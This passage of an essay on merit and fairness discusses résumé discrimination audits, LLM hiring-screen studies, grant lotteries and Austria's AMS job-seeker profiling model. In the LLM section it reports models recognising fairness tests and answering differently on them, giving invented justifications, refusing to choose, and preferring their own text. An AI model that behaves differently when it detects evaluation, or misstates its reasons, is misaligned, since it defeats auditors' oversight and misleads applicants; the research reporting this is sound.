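For most résumés, the method estimated that the chance of an employer refusing a deserved callback to a Black applicant was close to zero, but for a cluster of 100 to 200 it was about 60 per cent. Almost all of these were applications to be a sales representative. Zhang and colleagues suggest that jobs with a lot of customer contact leave more room for discrimination. Yet Bertrand and Mullainathan found no statistically detectable variation in the racial callback gap across occupations. Both findings could be right, since an average for a broad occupation can hide worse discrimination in one part of it. But at the usual callback rate, 200 résumés produce only about 16 callbacks, which is very little evidence for a figure as high as 60 per cent.

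Discrimination may also depend more on the employer than on the type of job. In *Reasonable Doubt*, Kline and Walters (2020) estimated from résumé experiments that only 17 per cent of employers discriminated by race. They tried to identify those employers, which requires sending several applications to each job. An estimate of what each applicant deserved can't identify them if it uses only the résumé, the city and the occupation.

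Zhang and colleagues also compared which applicants each method would select if the total number of callbacks stayed the same. Of the Black applicants selected by the desert method, a classifier with no correction would reject 65 per cent and one that ignored names would reject 34 per cent. These figures measure disagreement with the desert method, and the rejections are errors only if that method's assumptions are true.

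### Mistakes in the other direction

The second assumption is that white applicants never lose a callback they deserve, whether through reverse discrimination or by accident, as when a recruiter spills coffee on Emily's excellent résumé and throws it away. Zhang and colleagues defend it by pointing out that the original experiment found no sign of reverse discrimination. But the experiment compared averages, and white names can be favoured on average even if many white applicants are wrongly rejected. Those mistakes narrow the average gap in callbacks while adding to the number of wrong decisions, so 1.6 per cent is best read as a minimum.

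The method can allow for undeserved callbacks if someone supplies their frequency. Suppose employers in the worked example also called back 5 per cent of the Black applicants who did not deserve a callback. The same callbacks would imply that 14 per cent of lower-quality and 36 per cent of higher-quality résumés deserved one, instead of 20 and 40. The estimated share of wrong decisions would rise from 7.25 to 11 per cent. The table of callbacks does not show which of the two estimates is right.

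Zhang and colleagues recommend repeating the analysis with a range of such figures. In one set of simulations, a tenth of the deserving people in the advantaged group did not receive the favourable decision, and a tenth of the undeserving people in the disadvantaged group did. The desert method still ranked people better than the competing methods, but its 95 per cent confidence intervals for θ contained the true value only about 84 per cent of the time. Zhang and colleagues report that the results for the real résumés change little under mild or moderate violations of the assumptions but can change substantially under severe ones.

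The third assumption fits poorly with the experiment's findings. In the worked example, higher quality doubles the callbacks for Black names and raises those for white names by 64 per cent. The three assumptions imply that, whatever numbers are used, higher quality raises callbacks by at least as large a proportion for Black names as for white ones. Bertrand and Mullainathan found instead that it raised callbacks by nearly 30 per cent for white names and by less for Black names. The research centre J-PAL's summary of the experiment describes the increase for Black names as not statistically significant.

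The overall figures mix different kinds of applicant, so the assumptions could still hold among résumés that are alike in other respects. But the pattern is what we would expect if employers barely read past the name on a good résumé from a Black applicant, which would mean that quality does affect how unfairly they treat people. The pattern may also help explain why the estimated favouritism is so close to zero, since a method that can't return a negative share will tend to return zero when the data imply a negative one.

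Zhang and colleagues argue that the researchers' quality label could not have influenced employers' prejudice because employers never saw it. But if the label reflects nothing visible to employers beyond the recorded qualifications, it is hard to see how it could predict which résumés deserve a callback. If it does reflect something visible, employers could have reacted to that differently on Lakisha's résumé than on Emily's.

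### Qualifications taken as given

Even if all three assumptions were true, some philosophers would hesitate to call Y* desert. Zhang and colleagues define it as the decision an employer would have made without unfairness, which is closer to merit as the employer sees it. If employers reject everyone with an employment gap, whatever their race, then by that definition nobody with a gap "deserves" a callback.

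The first assumption also compares only people who already have the same qualifications. Suppose Lakisha has a two-year gap because earlier employers turned her away on account of her name. The desert method treats the gap as a fact about her, so the earlier discrimination lowers its estimate of what she deserves. The experiment avoided this problem because the researchers assigned experience and education without regard to race, but an employer using the method on real applicants would face it. On the narrow view of equal opportunity, the lower estimate is acceptable, but anyone who thought the university owed Myrtle something for her worse schooling will think the employer may owe Lakisha something too.

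Zhang and colleagues accept that a disadvantaged group may sometimes have a claim to extra support, and cite Rawls's principle that social arrangements should benefit the least advantaged most. Their method lets a decision maker specify how much more likely a member of that group should be to deserve the favourable decision than an equally qualified member of the other group. In the worked example, with five percentage points of support, 21 and 42 per cent of the Black applicants deserve a callback, against 16 and 37 per cent of the white applicants. The estimated share of deserved callbacks that employers refuse to Black applicants rises from 25 to 29 per cent.

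The five points have to come from outside the data. Zhang and colleagues justify support partly by its effects, such as improving a group's circumstances faster, but good consequences are not a desert base. One could instead argue that someone who gained the same qualifications against greater obstacles made more effort. That argument would appeal to desert, but it would also apply to a poor white applicant and would not apply to a rich Black one.

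### Language models and names

Many employers now screen applications with general-purpose language models instead of classifiers trained on their own files, and screening software has already led to lawsuits. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 14 models with pairs of profiles that differed only in having a typically Black or white name. The test was modelled on *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (Kline, Rose and Walters, 2022), an experiment with about 83,000 applications in which employers contacted applicants with Black names 2.1 percentage points less often than those with white names. Each language model saw one profile at a time, with a real advertisement for an entry-level job, and answered yes or no to whether the applicant should get a telephone interview. In the table, a positive gap means that profiles with white names received more yes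 answers.

| Model | Pairs where only the white name got a yes | Pairs where only the Black name got a yes | Gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo (2023) | 953 | 443 | +2.12 |
| GPT-4o-mini (2024) | 381 | 527 | −0.61 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (2024) | 1,460 | 2,183 | −3.01 |
| GPT-oss-120b (2025) | 1,382 | 1,421 | −0.16 |
| GPT-5.4-mini (2026) | 871 | 904 | −0.14 |

The one model from 2023 reproduced the human bias. Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black names by a statistically significant margin (seven after correction for the number of tests) and four showed no clear gap. Most later models also favoured women over men. Gao and colleagues think developers' efforts to remove bias after initial training may explain the change. In *Bias in the Tails* (2026), Black and Hispanic women also tended to get the highest scores for full résumés and white men the lowest, though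 the differences were small.

These results violate the desert method's second assumption, that Black applicants are never favoured. They also show that an average gap can reveal little about merit. GPT-oss-120b had almost no gap, so halving it would suggest that fewer than one decision in 1,000 was wrong, but the model gave different answers to identical candidates in 2,803 of 24,024 pairs. At least one answer in each of those pairs must have been wrong, so nearly 6 per cent or more of all its decisions were wrong. Some of these differences may be random variation between runs rather than a reaction to the names, but applicants don't deserve to lose interviews by chance either.

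Newer models show smaller group differences. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) gave five of them, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, applications for jobs, loans and urgent medical care under 40 different names. The models rated applications one at a time, made yes-or-no decisions and ranked candidates in groups of four. None of the 36 planned comparisons between racial groups was significant after correction. In hiring, the estimates are consistent with a penalty to Black names of at most about a twentieth of a place in the ranking.

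The candidate listed first gained about a tenth of a place in the rankings. This was roughly twice the largest effect of race on the same rankings, although the difference between the two effects was within the margin of error. Nobody deserves a better rank for being listed first, but an employer can deal with this by shuffling the résumés.

The models also identified obvious tests. When given one profile under four names, they always ranked the candidates equal, and when asked an open-ended question about the request's purpose, they called it a test of fairness or bias 89 per cent of the time. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore took their ranking results from groups of candidates who also differed in quality, which the models described as a test only 2 per cent of the time. An employer that checks its software with identical résumés may not learn how it treats résumés that differ.

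The choice of question can reverse which gender a model favours. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, made 12 versions of each of 2,484 résumés, one for each combination of two genders and six ethnic groups, and asked five older models to estimate a salary. Every model's average estimate was higher for the male versions, by 1 to 3 per cent. GPT-4o-mini's was $899 higher, though in Gao and colleagues' test the same model favoured women for interviews. An audit of interviews alone would have missed the difference in estimated salary.

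Part of the salary gap came from describing the male versions with words such as "decisive" and the female versions with words such as "empathetic", as people often do. When both versions used the same description, the male name, title and pronouns still raised the salary estimate in three of four models acting as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four acting as a senior expert. The work history, education and skills never changed, so neither part of the gap was a reward for anything the candidate had done.

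### Whether models choose the better candidate

A screener could treat every group alike and still be bad at judging merit. Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, object to testing models against past hires or human ratings, since people make biased and mistaken decisions too. They instead built pairs of résumés in which one candidate had all the relevant qualifications of the other plus one, two or three more, so the right answer did not depend on a recruiter's judgment.

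When the candidates differed by three qualifications, the best models chose the stronger one 99 per cent of the time. When they differed by one, Claude Sonnet 4 did so in 87 to 93 per cent of pairs, GPT-5 in 83 to 90 per cent, and Llama 3.3 70B in only 44 to 50 per cent. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and the larger and newer ones generally did better. Most models' errors were refusals to choose, which a human can correct by reading both résumés. Accuracy was about nine percentage points lower on real résumés from an online forum.

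When two candidates had the same qualifications, a valid screener should have called it a tie. Most of the models picked one candidate more than 10 per cent of the time when the résumés indicated race or gender, sometimes with an invented reason such as better formatting. When the models had to choose, they picked white men least often overall, although GPT-5 showed almost no difference between groups.

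This is the most direct evidence about merit in any of the audits, but it covers only easy comparisons. Employers more often have to choose between someone with an extra certificate and someone with an extra year of experience, and the method provides no right answer for those cases. The method also counts listed qualifications, so, like the desert method, it doesn't account for how people got them.

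### Applications written by models

Applicants use language models too, which creates an advantage unrelated to race or sex. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, took 2,245 résumés written by people and had several models rewrite the opening summary of each. Each model then chose between its own summary and the human one for the same candidate.

They adapted the equal opportunity measure to this case by treating summaries written by the screening model and summaries written by people as the two groups, and good writing as the true label. The measure then tests whether equally good summaries have the same chance of being chosen, and here they did not. After statistical controls for quality, the larger models were 67 to 82 percentage points more likely to choose their own summary than the human one. GPT-4o had the largest gap, choosing its own summary about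 91 times in 100. In simulated shortlists, applicants who had used the same model as the employer were 23 to 60 per cent more likely to get an interview than those who wrote their own summary.

Telling the models to ignore who had written the text reduced GPT-4o's 82-point gap to 61 and Llama 3.3 70B's 79-point gap to 30. A majority vote with two small models that had little of this bias reduced the gaps to 30 and 23.

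Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026), in *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, asked what happens when every applicant uses a model. Eleven models wrote cover letters for 50 candidates for each of ten jobs, and nine of them scored the results. In the worst combination, the 25 stronger candidates used a small model that runs on a laptop and the 25 weaker ones used DeepSeek V3.2. About two of the stronger candidates lost their place in the top half because of the choice of model. Roughly two more would have lost it even if everyone had used the same model, because adding cover letters also changed the ranking.

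The screening models mostly rewarded style, especially how closely a letter echoed the job advertisement. *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (2026) similarly found that AI polishing and layout changes were among the factors that most destabilised models' judgements. Writing skill may be a merit in a press officer, but under the aboutness principle an applicant can't deserve a job for prose that reflects her software's ability rather than her own.

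Pagan and colleagues worry that the disadvantage will fall on people who can't pay for the better models. Whether it does depends on what companies offer for free, and many chatbots have free versions. Employers can reduce the problem by relying less on letters. When the screening models received the candidate's CV as well as the letter, the largest average advantage of any writing model fell from 0.45 to 0.12 points on a ten-point scale.

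## Choosing between candidates when merit is uncertain

Castleman and colleagues knew which of two résumés was better because they had made one by adding qualifications to the other. A committee that awards research grants has no such certainty about which proposal is better, and its reviewers often disagree. 虎嗅网's *为什么越来越多科研基金，开始用抽签决定谁拿经费？* (2026), a Chinese report on how funders choose, describes a study in which 43 reviewers scored the same 25 American grant proposals and barely agreed. At the Swiss National Science Foundation, the best and worst proposals are easy to identify, but the rest cluster around a grade of B, and the money runs out partway through that group.

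### The rule that a worse candidate should not win

*Fairness in Ranking under Uncertainty* (Singh, Kempe and Joachims, 2021) begins with a rule that most people who believe in merit would accept: if A's merits are at least as strong as B's, A should get at least as much as B. A funder that knew every candidate's merit could follow this rule by ranking the candidates and funding them from the top down, but funders usually know only roughly how good each candidate is.

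Suppose two proposals compete for one grant. The reviews suggest that A's true merit lies between 62 and 82 and B's between 58 and 78, with every value in each range equally likely. A strict ranking by midpoint puts A first, with 72 to B's 68, so A gets the grant. But there is a 32 per cent chance that B is the better proposal.

Since the funder can't be sure that either choice follows the rule, Singh and colleagues replace it with a rule about probabilities. If A is at least as good as B with probability ρ, the funder should treat A at least as well as B with probability at least ρ. Here that means a lottery in which A has a 68 per cent chance of the grant and B has a 32 per cent chance. They call the new rule an axiom and do not try to prove it.

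The lottery picks the worse proposal more often than the ranking does. This happens when A is better and B wins the draw, or the reverse, which has a probability of 0.68 × 0.32 + 0.32 × 0.68, or about 44 per cent. But the ranking's mistakes all go against B, whereas the lottery wrongly rejects each proposal about 22 per cent of the time. Anyone who prefers the lottery must therefore care about whom the mistakes harm as well as how many there are.

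### Three candidates and two grants

For longer lists, Singh and colleagues require that, for every candidate x and every number of places k,

P(x is placed in the top k) ≥ φ × P(x is among the k best)

The first probability depends on the funder's procedure and the second on the funder's evidence. The fraction φ ranges from 0, which imposes no requirement, to 1, which is called fully fair. A funder can reach 1 by drawing a merit for each candidate from the range of plausible values and ranking the candidates by the values drawn. A candidate who is among the best ten in 30 per cent of possible worlds then has a 30 per cent chance of being ranked in the top ten.

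In an example adapted from theirs, Ines, Jonas and Kofi apply for two grants. Ines's project is certain to succeed. Jonas's and Kofi's each have an even chance of succeeding, and all successes are equally valuable. If we break ties at random, Ines is among the best two with probability 22/24, and Jonas and Kofi with probability 13/24 each.

| | Chance of being among the best two | Fund Ines and Jonas | Fund Ines, toss a coin for the other grant | Fully fair lottery |
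|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | 92% | 100% | 100% | 92% |
| Jonas | 54% | 100% | 50% | 54% |
| Kofi | 54% | 0% | 50% | 54% |
| Expected successes | | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.46 |

Always funding Ines and Jonas gives Kofi no chance, so φ is 0 for the choice of two winners. Always funding Ines and tossing a coin between the two men raises φ to 12/13, or 0.92, without reducing the expected number of successes. Moving from there to full fairness reduces that number by 0.04, and Ines then loses the draw 8 per cent of the time. She can lose because in some possible worlds all three projects succeed and one has to miss out. But the funder holds the draw without knowing which projects will succeed, so Ines may lose to a project that fails.

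The definition uses only the order of candidates' merits. Suppose one proposal is sure to produce one unit of benefit, and another has a 1 per cent chance of producing 1,000 units and otherwise produces nothing. The risky proposal produces ten times as much benefit on average, but a fully fair funder may choose it at most 1 per cent of the time. Singh and colleagues answer that a funder that wants rare breakthroughs should define merit as the chance of a breakthrough. The risky proposal would then always win, so in such cases the definition of merit affects the choice much more than the fairness rule does.

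### What the fair rankings cost

Singh and colleagues tested the idea on film ratings, defining a film's merit as its average rating. They estimated merit from a tenth of the ratings and ranked sets of 40 films. Fully fair rankings scored less than one percentage point below the best available ranking on a standard measure of usefulness that gives most weight to the top of the list. The largest loss under any settings they tried was 2 per cent, which they say the industry would consider substantial.

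They also built a system that recommended papers to people attending a computer science conference in 2020. It randomly gave 213 users ordinary rankings and 248 users fully fair ones. The fair rankings roughly halved the number of papers in the group that users saw least. Users viewed about 10.8 pages of recommendations on average with either ranking. Those with fair rankings read an average of 2.7 abstracts, compared with 3.7 for the others. No difference in activity was statistically significant, but the experiment was too small to rule out a real loss.

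Fairness can reduce usefulness far more when the decision maker has much less information about some candidates than about others. In another of their examples, a job site recommends one person. One candidate, from the majority group, is known to have a merit of 1. Among ten minority candidates, one has a merit of, say, 1.1 and the rest have none, but the site has no information about which one it is. A site that maximizes usefulness recommends the majority candidate. A fully fair site gives each minority candidate a 10 per cent chance and the majority candidate none, because he is certainly not the best. The average merit of its recommendations falls from 1 to 0.11.

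Singh and colleagues see an advantage in this, because the fair site has a strong reason to learn more about minority candidates. Finding the best one would raise its result from 0.11 to 1.1, whereas the other site would gain only 0.1. Hardt and colleagues made a similar argument for moving the burden of poor prediction from borrowers to lenders. But until the site learns more, nine recommendations in ten go to someone with less merit than the majority candidate. He could fairly complain that he is passed over because the site knows too little about the minority candidates.

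### Treating similar people similarly

Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, gave a different reason for not separating close candidates sharply. Their principle of individual fairness is that a decision maker should treat people similarly if they are similar with respect to the task. Let d(x, y) measure how different two people are, from 0 for no relevant difference to 1 for the greatest. For yes-or-no decisions, one version of the principle requires

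|P(x is accepted) − P(y is accepted)| ≤ d(x, y)

At the accounting firm that rejected Omar, an applicant with a score of 0.60 was certain to be accepted and one with 0.59 was certain to be rejected, so their probabilities of acceptance differed by 1. That breaks the rule unless a difference of 0.01 in score makes two people as different as they could be. Any other threshold would create the same problem for a different pair of applicants.

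Randomizing solves the problem. Suppose d is five times the difference in scores, up to a maximum of 1. The firm could reject everyone below 0.50, accept everyone above 0.70 and let the chance of acceptance rise steadily in between. Omar, with 0.55, would have a 25 per cent chance, and Ruth, with 0.62, would have 60 per cent. Their chances differ by 0.35, five times the difference in their scores. Giving everybody the same chance would also satisfy the rule, so Dwork and colleagues look for the fair procedure that best serves the decision maker's goals.

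Someone has to decide how to measure similarity, which Dwork and colleagues call one of the most challenging parts of their approach. They suggest that a regulator might impose the measure or a civil rights organisation might propose one, and that it should be public. Singh and colleagues avoid needing this measure by asking what the evidence shows about each person's merit. If an admissions officer thinks tutoring has raised rich applicants' scores, she should say how much merit she thinks a given score indicates for a rich applicant and for a poor one. That makes her assumptions easier to examine, but she still has to make the judgement that separated Daisy from Myrtle. If she bases that judgement on biased records of past decisions, her lottery will be biased too.

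The two approaches differ most when there is no uncertainty. If an infallible examiner finds that one candidate's merit is 88 and another's is 87, Singh and colleagues would let the better candidate have the only place. Dwork and colleagues would still require the two to have similar chances if one mark counts as a small difference. The view of Dwork and colleagues suits people who object, as Napoletano did about university places, when a tiny difference in ability determines who gets something very valuable.

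### Lotteries for research grants

Funders already use several kinds of partial lottery, in which reviewers narrow the field and a random draw decides the rest. Goldberg, Fanti and Shah (2025), in *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty*, compare these lotteries with their own method, MERIT. The methods start from a range of plausible quality for each proposal, such as the range from its lowest to its highest review score.

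| Method | Who gets the money | Can a clearly better proposal lose to a worse one? |
|---|---|---|
| Strict ranking | The proposals with the best single estimates | No |
| Draw above a threshold | A random selection of everyone who meets a minimum standard | Yes |
| Swiss method | Everyone whose range is wholly above the funding line, then an equal draw among those whose range includes it | No |
| MERIT | A draw in which chances depend on which ranges overlap | No |

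"Clearly better" means that one proposal's whole range lies above the other's. If two ranges overlap, MERIT assumes that either proposal could be better and does not estimate how likely that is. It then looks for the chances of selection, p, that do best under the least favourable possible ranking σ:

maximize over p: min over σ of Σ pᵢ × 1[σ(i) ≤ k]

The sum is the expected number of the true best k proposals that the funder selects. Suppose four proposals have these ranges:

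| Proposal | Range | Chance with one grant | Chance with two grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 to 9 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 2 | 5 to 8 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 4 to 6 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 4 | 4 to 6 | 0 | 1/3 |

If the funder has one grant to give, only proposals 1 and 2 could be the best. If it has two, proposal 1 is certainly among the best two, but any of the remaining proposals could be the other. A funder that chose proposals 1 and 2 outright could be sure of funding only one of the best two. MERIT's draw selects 1.33 of the best two on average, whatever the true order.

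Oddly, proposal 2 is less likely to be funded when there is more money. Goldberg and colleagues proved that any method that always does best in the worst case must sometimes have this effect. The Swiss method has the same fault. In Swiss reviews from 2020, Goldberg and colleagues found proposals whose chance would have fallen from 75 to 52 per cent if the foundation had funded 90 projects instead of 89. The foundation would find it hard to explain to an applicant why she deserved a smaller chance because it could afford another grant.

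MERIT did about as well as the Swiss method in simulations that used the Swiss model of how reviewers make mistakes. It did better in the worst case, which it was designed for, selecting up to 19 percentage points more of the best proposals. The choice may matter little in practice, because with the ranges from the Swiss model, both methods would have used a draw for fewer than 4 per cent of the 353 proposals.

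Goldberg and colleagues also proved that when a funder has a complete set of probabilities and trusts them, some fixed choice will always do at least as well on average as a lottery. So the argument that a lottery helps a funder find good projects works only if the funder distrusts its probabilities or wants protection against the worst case. Singh and colleagues' argument from fairness to candidates doesn't depend on either condition, but it requires probabilities and means accepting a loss in average results.

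In all the lotteries in the table, a trivial difference in scores can still greatly change a proposal's chance of funding. Suppose two proposals share an equal draw for the last grant. If one reviewer gives a third proposal an extra point and this brings it into the draw, its chance rises from zero to a third, and each of the others' falls from a half to a third. Goldberg, Fanti and Shah (2026), in *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection*, found in real reviews that changing one score by one point could alter an applicant's chance by more than 30 percentage points.

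They propose a lottery in which chances rise in a straight line with the average score:

chance = w × score + b, with anything below 0 counted as 0 and anything above 1 as 1

The funder chooses the slope w and adjusts b until the chances add up to the number of grants. With two grants, a slope of 2 and four proposals scoring 0.2, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9, b is −0.6 and the chances are 0, 20, 80 and 100 per cent. Raising the second score from 0.4 to 0.5 would lift that proposal's chance only to 30 per cent. Goldberg and colleagues point out that other researchers had shown this kind of rule to be the best way of choosing good candidates while satisfying individual fairness.

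### What funders have found

Since 2022, the British Academy has awarded its small research grants by drawing lots among applications that meet a set standard. About 60 per cent of applications meet it. According to the Academy's *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025), applications rose by about 70 per cent. The share of applications from researchers of Asian or Asian British heritage rose from 13 to 19 per cent, and their share of awards rose from 11 to 17 per cent.

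Most of that change came from a shift in who applied. Asian researchers' share of awards was about 85 per cent of their share of applications before the trial and 89 per cent afterwards, so their success relative to other applicants hardly changed. Perhaps people who had expected to lose under the old system now thought it worth applying. The Academy has extended the trial to 2028, partly because it doesn't yet know how good the resulting research will be. Times Higher Education's *Grants awarded by lottery popular with minority, junior scholars* (2025) says the Academy's head has also reported greater acceptance among rejected applicants.

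At the Volkswagen Foundation in Germany, a panel filters out weak proposals and picks the strongest for half the money, and the foundation draws the other winners at random from those that remain (Research Professional News, *As more funders experiment with awarding grants by lottery*). DORA (2025), an initiative to reform how institutions assess research, reports that the panel's choices and the lottery's winners had very similar publications, patents and effects on careers. Either the panel couldn't tell which of the good proposals were best, or these measures don't capture what it saw in them. No applicants complained.

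A foundation in Hamburg draws lots before the review to decide who may submit a full application. Huxiu reports an estimated saving of about 68 per cent in review costs, and women's share of the awards rose from 38 to about 47 per cent.

Other funders doubt that lotteries save time. In Times Higher Education's *Reputation risks of lotteries for research grants inhibit funders*, one research leader says reviewers took longer because they had to identify every proposal bad enough to embarrass the organisation if it won the draw.

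### Whether a lottery wrongs the more deserving

Nauta (2026), in *Lottery proposals*, argues that science is bound to suffer as funders discourage expert judgement. Someone who believes in desert can also object that if the better of two applicants loses a draw, she has not received what she deserved, and the funder chose a procedure that allowed this.

The objection is strong against a draw among all proposals above a threshold, where one that every reviewer thought outstanding has the same chance as one that barely passed. It is weaker against the Swiss method and MERIT, which use chance only where the reviews don't settle the order. In those cases, a ranking can also pass over the more deserving applicant. The Transmitter's *How about adding an element of chance to grant review?* (2026) points out that, above a certain quality, luck has always played a part in science funding.

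An article in The Scientist describes two projects that had the same score to the second decimal place. The funder preferred women in a tie, but both applicants were women, so some committee members voted, for reasons that nobody recorded clearly. The loser appealed and got her grant because the decision was not replicable. Singh and colleagues similarly say that an employer who hires someone with a grade average of 3.91 over someone with 3.90 can defend the rule, but is essentially breaking a tie at random.

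Ranking can also lead many funders to make the same mistake. Suppose ten funders, each with one grant, use the same reviews to choose between proposals A and B, and there is a 32 per cent chance that B is better. If every funder chooses the higher-ranked proposal, A is offered all ten grants. If each funder instead holds its own lottery, with a 68 per cent chance of choosing A and a 32 per cent chance of choosing B, A gets about seven offers on average and B about three, and there is only a 2 per cent chance that B gets none.

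With a single grant this reply is less persuasive, because nothing later makes up for a bad draw. Singh and colleagues accept that even a coin toss between equals is fair only beforehand, since afterwards one has the job and the other doesn't. The desert theorist can also point out that B's 32 per cent is a fact about the funder's evidence. Under the aboutness principle, the reviewers' uncertainty can't make B deserve a chance of that size, but it can't make A deserve certainty either. The best defence of the lottery therefore appeals to fairness, much like Broome's case for giving equal claims equal chances. The lottery shares out the risk of a mistake that the funder can't avoid, and it should stop as soon as better evidence shows who deserves the grant.

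### When merit depends on who else is chosen

All these methods assume that each candidate has their own merit, even if nobody knows it exactly. 虎嗅网's report mentions an objection from philosophers of science that a project's value depends on the methods it relies on and the existing questions it answers. Experts can take this into account, but not if projects are chosen at random. Ranking projects by separate scores has a similar weakness. Two plans to test the same drug may both be excellent, but once a funder has paid for one, the other may add little.

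In *On Meritocracy in Optimal Set Selection*, Kleine Buening, Segal and colleagues (2022) study this problem using the example of an engineering team with room for two people. The table shows how useful each pair of candidates would be.

| Team | Usefulness |
|---|---|
| Alice and Bob | 2 |
| Alice and Carlos | 1 |
| Carlos and David | 1 |
| Any other pair | 0 |

The best team is Alice and Bob. If Alice turns the job down, the best remaining team is Carlos and David, so Bob is rejected although nothing about him has changed.

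Economists often divide credit for joint work by the Shapley value, which averages what a person adds to every possible group. It gives Alice 1/6, Bob and Carlos 0, and David −1/6. (Values can be negative because the example counts a team of three as useless.) Kleine Buening and colleagues object that this gives weight to teams that no sensible employer would choose. They instead weight each group by the probability that the employer selects it:

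expected marginal contribution of i = Σ π(S) × [U(S with i) − U(S)]

Here π(S) is the probability of selecting group S, and U is its usefulness. Suppose the employer never picks David without Alice and is otherwise equally likely to pick any group. Alice's contribution is then 3/12, Bob's 1/12, Carlos's −1/12 and David's −2/12. Bob and Carlos had equal Shapley values, but Bob is now ahead because the employer has ruled out the pair of Carlos and David.

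On this account, a selection is meritocratic only if the employer never gives one person a better chance than another whose selection instead would make the group more useful. In simulated admissions based on Norwegian university data, the most useful selections were also meritocratic when the university could choose any group it liked. When it had to use a fixed formula based on applicants' features or meet a group fairness requirement, its selections became either less useful or less meritocratic. Admitting everyone above a certain test score can have the same effect, although many people would consider that a model merit-based rule.

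A person's contribution to a team is merit in the sense that it serves the institution's goal, but it is a doubtful basis for desert. Bob might say that working well with Alice is a fact about him, and perhaps he deserves some credit if he learned to do it. But he may contribute less if she takes another job, and he can hardly deserve less for that reason. Mulligan's widget maker, Matt, is a harder case for the employer, because a measure of expected contribution would count his colleagues' sabotage against him.

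## Support for job seekers and whether merit should decide

Funders, employers and universities usually want the candidate with the strongest record, but an agency that helps unemployed people may have reason to prefer someone with a weak record. A person who will soon find work anyway would gain little from a training course. Austria's public employment service, the AMS, faced this choice when it built a classifier to help its advisers distribute courses and subsidies.

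### The Austrian system

The AMS began work on the system, known as AMAS, in 2016 and planned to require its advisers to use it from January 2021. *Das AMS-Arbeitsmarktchancen-Modell* (Holl, Kernbeiß and Wagner-Pinter, 2018) describes how it worked. For each person who registered as unemployed, the system estimated a short-term chance of getting at least 90 days of unsubsidised work within seven months and a long-term chance of getting at least 180 days of work within two years. People with a short-term chance above 66 per cent went into the high group, people with a long-term chance below 25 per cent went into the low group, and everyone else went into the middle group.

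The published equation for the short-term chance adds up a weight for each characteristic and converts the total, x, into a probability:

chance = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

The starting point is an Austrian man under 30 who has only compulsory schooling, has worked steadily in services, has no health impairment and lives in a region with plenty of work. His x is 0.10, which gives him a 52 per cent chance. The table shows how that chance shifts when one thing about him changes.

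| Change | Weight | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Completed apprenticeship | +0.28 | 59% |
| Citizen of a country outside the EU | −0.05 | 51% |
| Aged 30 to 49 | −0.13 | 49% |
| Aged 50 or over | −0.70 | 35% |
| Health impairment | −0.67 | 36% |
| Woman | −0.14 | 49% |
| Woman with care duties | −0.14 − 0.15 | 45% |

The model counted care duties only for women, so a father raising children alone would have kept his 52 per cent.

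Critics complained that the weights reproduced discrimination by employers. A lower score could help or harm a woman, depending on which group boundary she was near. A man with a short-term chance of 68 per cent belonged to the high group, while an otherwise identical woman had a chance of 65 per cent and belonged to the middle group. VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm* reports that the AMS meant to give the middle group the most support, so the lower score was to her advantage. If the long-term equation gave sex a similar weight, a woman just above the lower boundary would have dropped from the middle group to the low one and lost support.

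Accounts differ on how much she would have lost. Achterhold, Mühlböck and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness in Algorithmic Profiling*, write that the AMS would send the low group to outside providers and give them none of its own support measures. PPC Land, a trade publication that reported on the later court case, says the low group had access to 90 to 95 per cent of measures, but not to expensive specialised training.

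Achterhold and colleagues also carried out the first test of the model's fairness on real people, using records of young job seekers in Vienna. The model put more than 30 per cent of them in the wrong category. Despite the deduction for being a woman, it also tended to place women in the high group by mistake. Many women would have missed out on help because the model overrated their prospects.

In August 2020 the Austrian data protection authority banned the system from January 2021 unless the AMS had a suitable legal basis for it by then. The Federal Administrative Court lifted the ban in December 2020, but Austria's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2023), set that judgment aside. European law restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. Two weeks before the Austrian ruling, in a case about German credit scores, the Court of Justice of the European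 Union had ruled that calculating a score can itself be such a decision if someone else's action depends heavily on it. It was therefore not enough that AMS advisers made the final decision, and the lower court had to examine how much they relied on the score.

On 1 September 2025 the lower court again ruled for the AMS. It found that advisers always interviewed the job seeker before assessing their chances and could correct the result, and that the software could not overwrite a correction. Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025) notes that the authority could still bring an extraordinary appeal. The AMS had already deleted the system's data in 2020, and its head, Johannes Kopf, said it would not revive the project. Because the dispute was about data protection, no court had to decide whether the middle group had the best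 claim to support.

### One training place and three job seekers

*Distributive Justice and Fairness Metrics in Automated Decision-making* (Kuppler, Kern and colleagues, 2021) lists rival principles that an employment service might follow. We can try these principles out on three invented people who want the last place on a course.

Lukas is a 45-year-old factory worker with an apprenticeship and one short spell of unemployment in the last four years. Karin, 34, also completed an apprenticeship but has worked little recently because she looks after a small child. Emil is 52, left school early, has a health impairment and was out of work for a long time before his last job. The scores come from the Austrian equation, and the other figures are made up.

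| | Lukas | Karin | Emil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-term chance of work | 74% | 31% | 10% |
| Austrian group | High | Middle | Low |
| Years in work | 27 | 9 | 12 |
| Monthly income | €1,900 | €1,300 | €900 |
| Increase in chance if trained | 4 points | 20 points | 6 points |

If people deserve support for what they have contributed, Lukas gets the place, although he needs it least. A principle of need, or sufficiency, requires that everybody have enough. If enough is set at €1,400 a month, this principle rules out Lukas but gives no reason to prefer Karin or Emil. Under a principle of priority, helping someone matters more morally the worse off they are, which favours Emil. Karin gets the place if the service wants the course to do as much good as possible.

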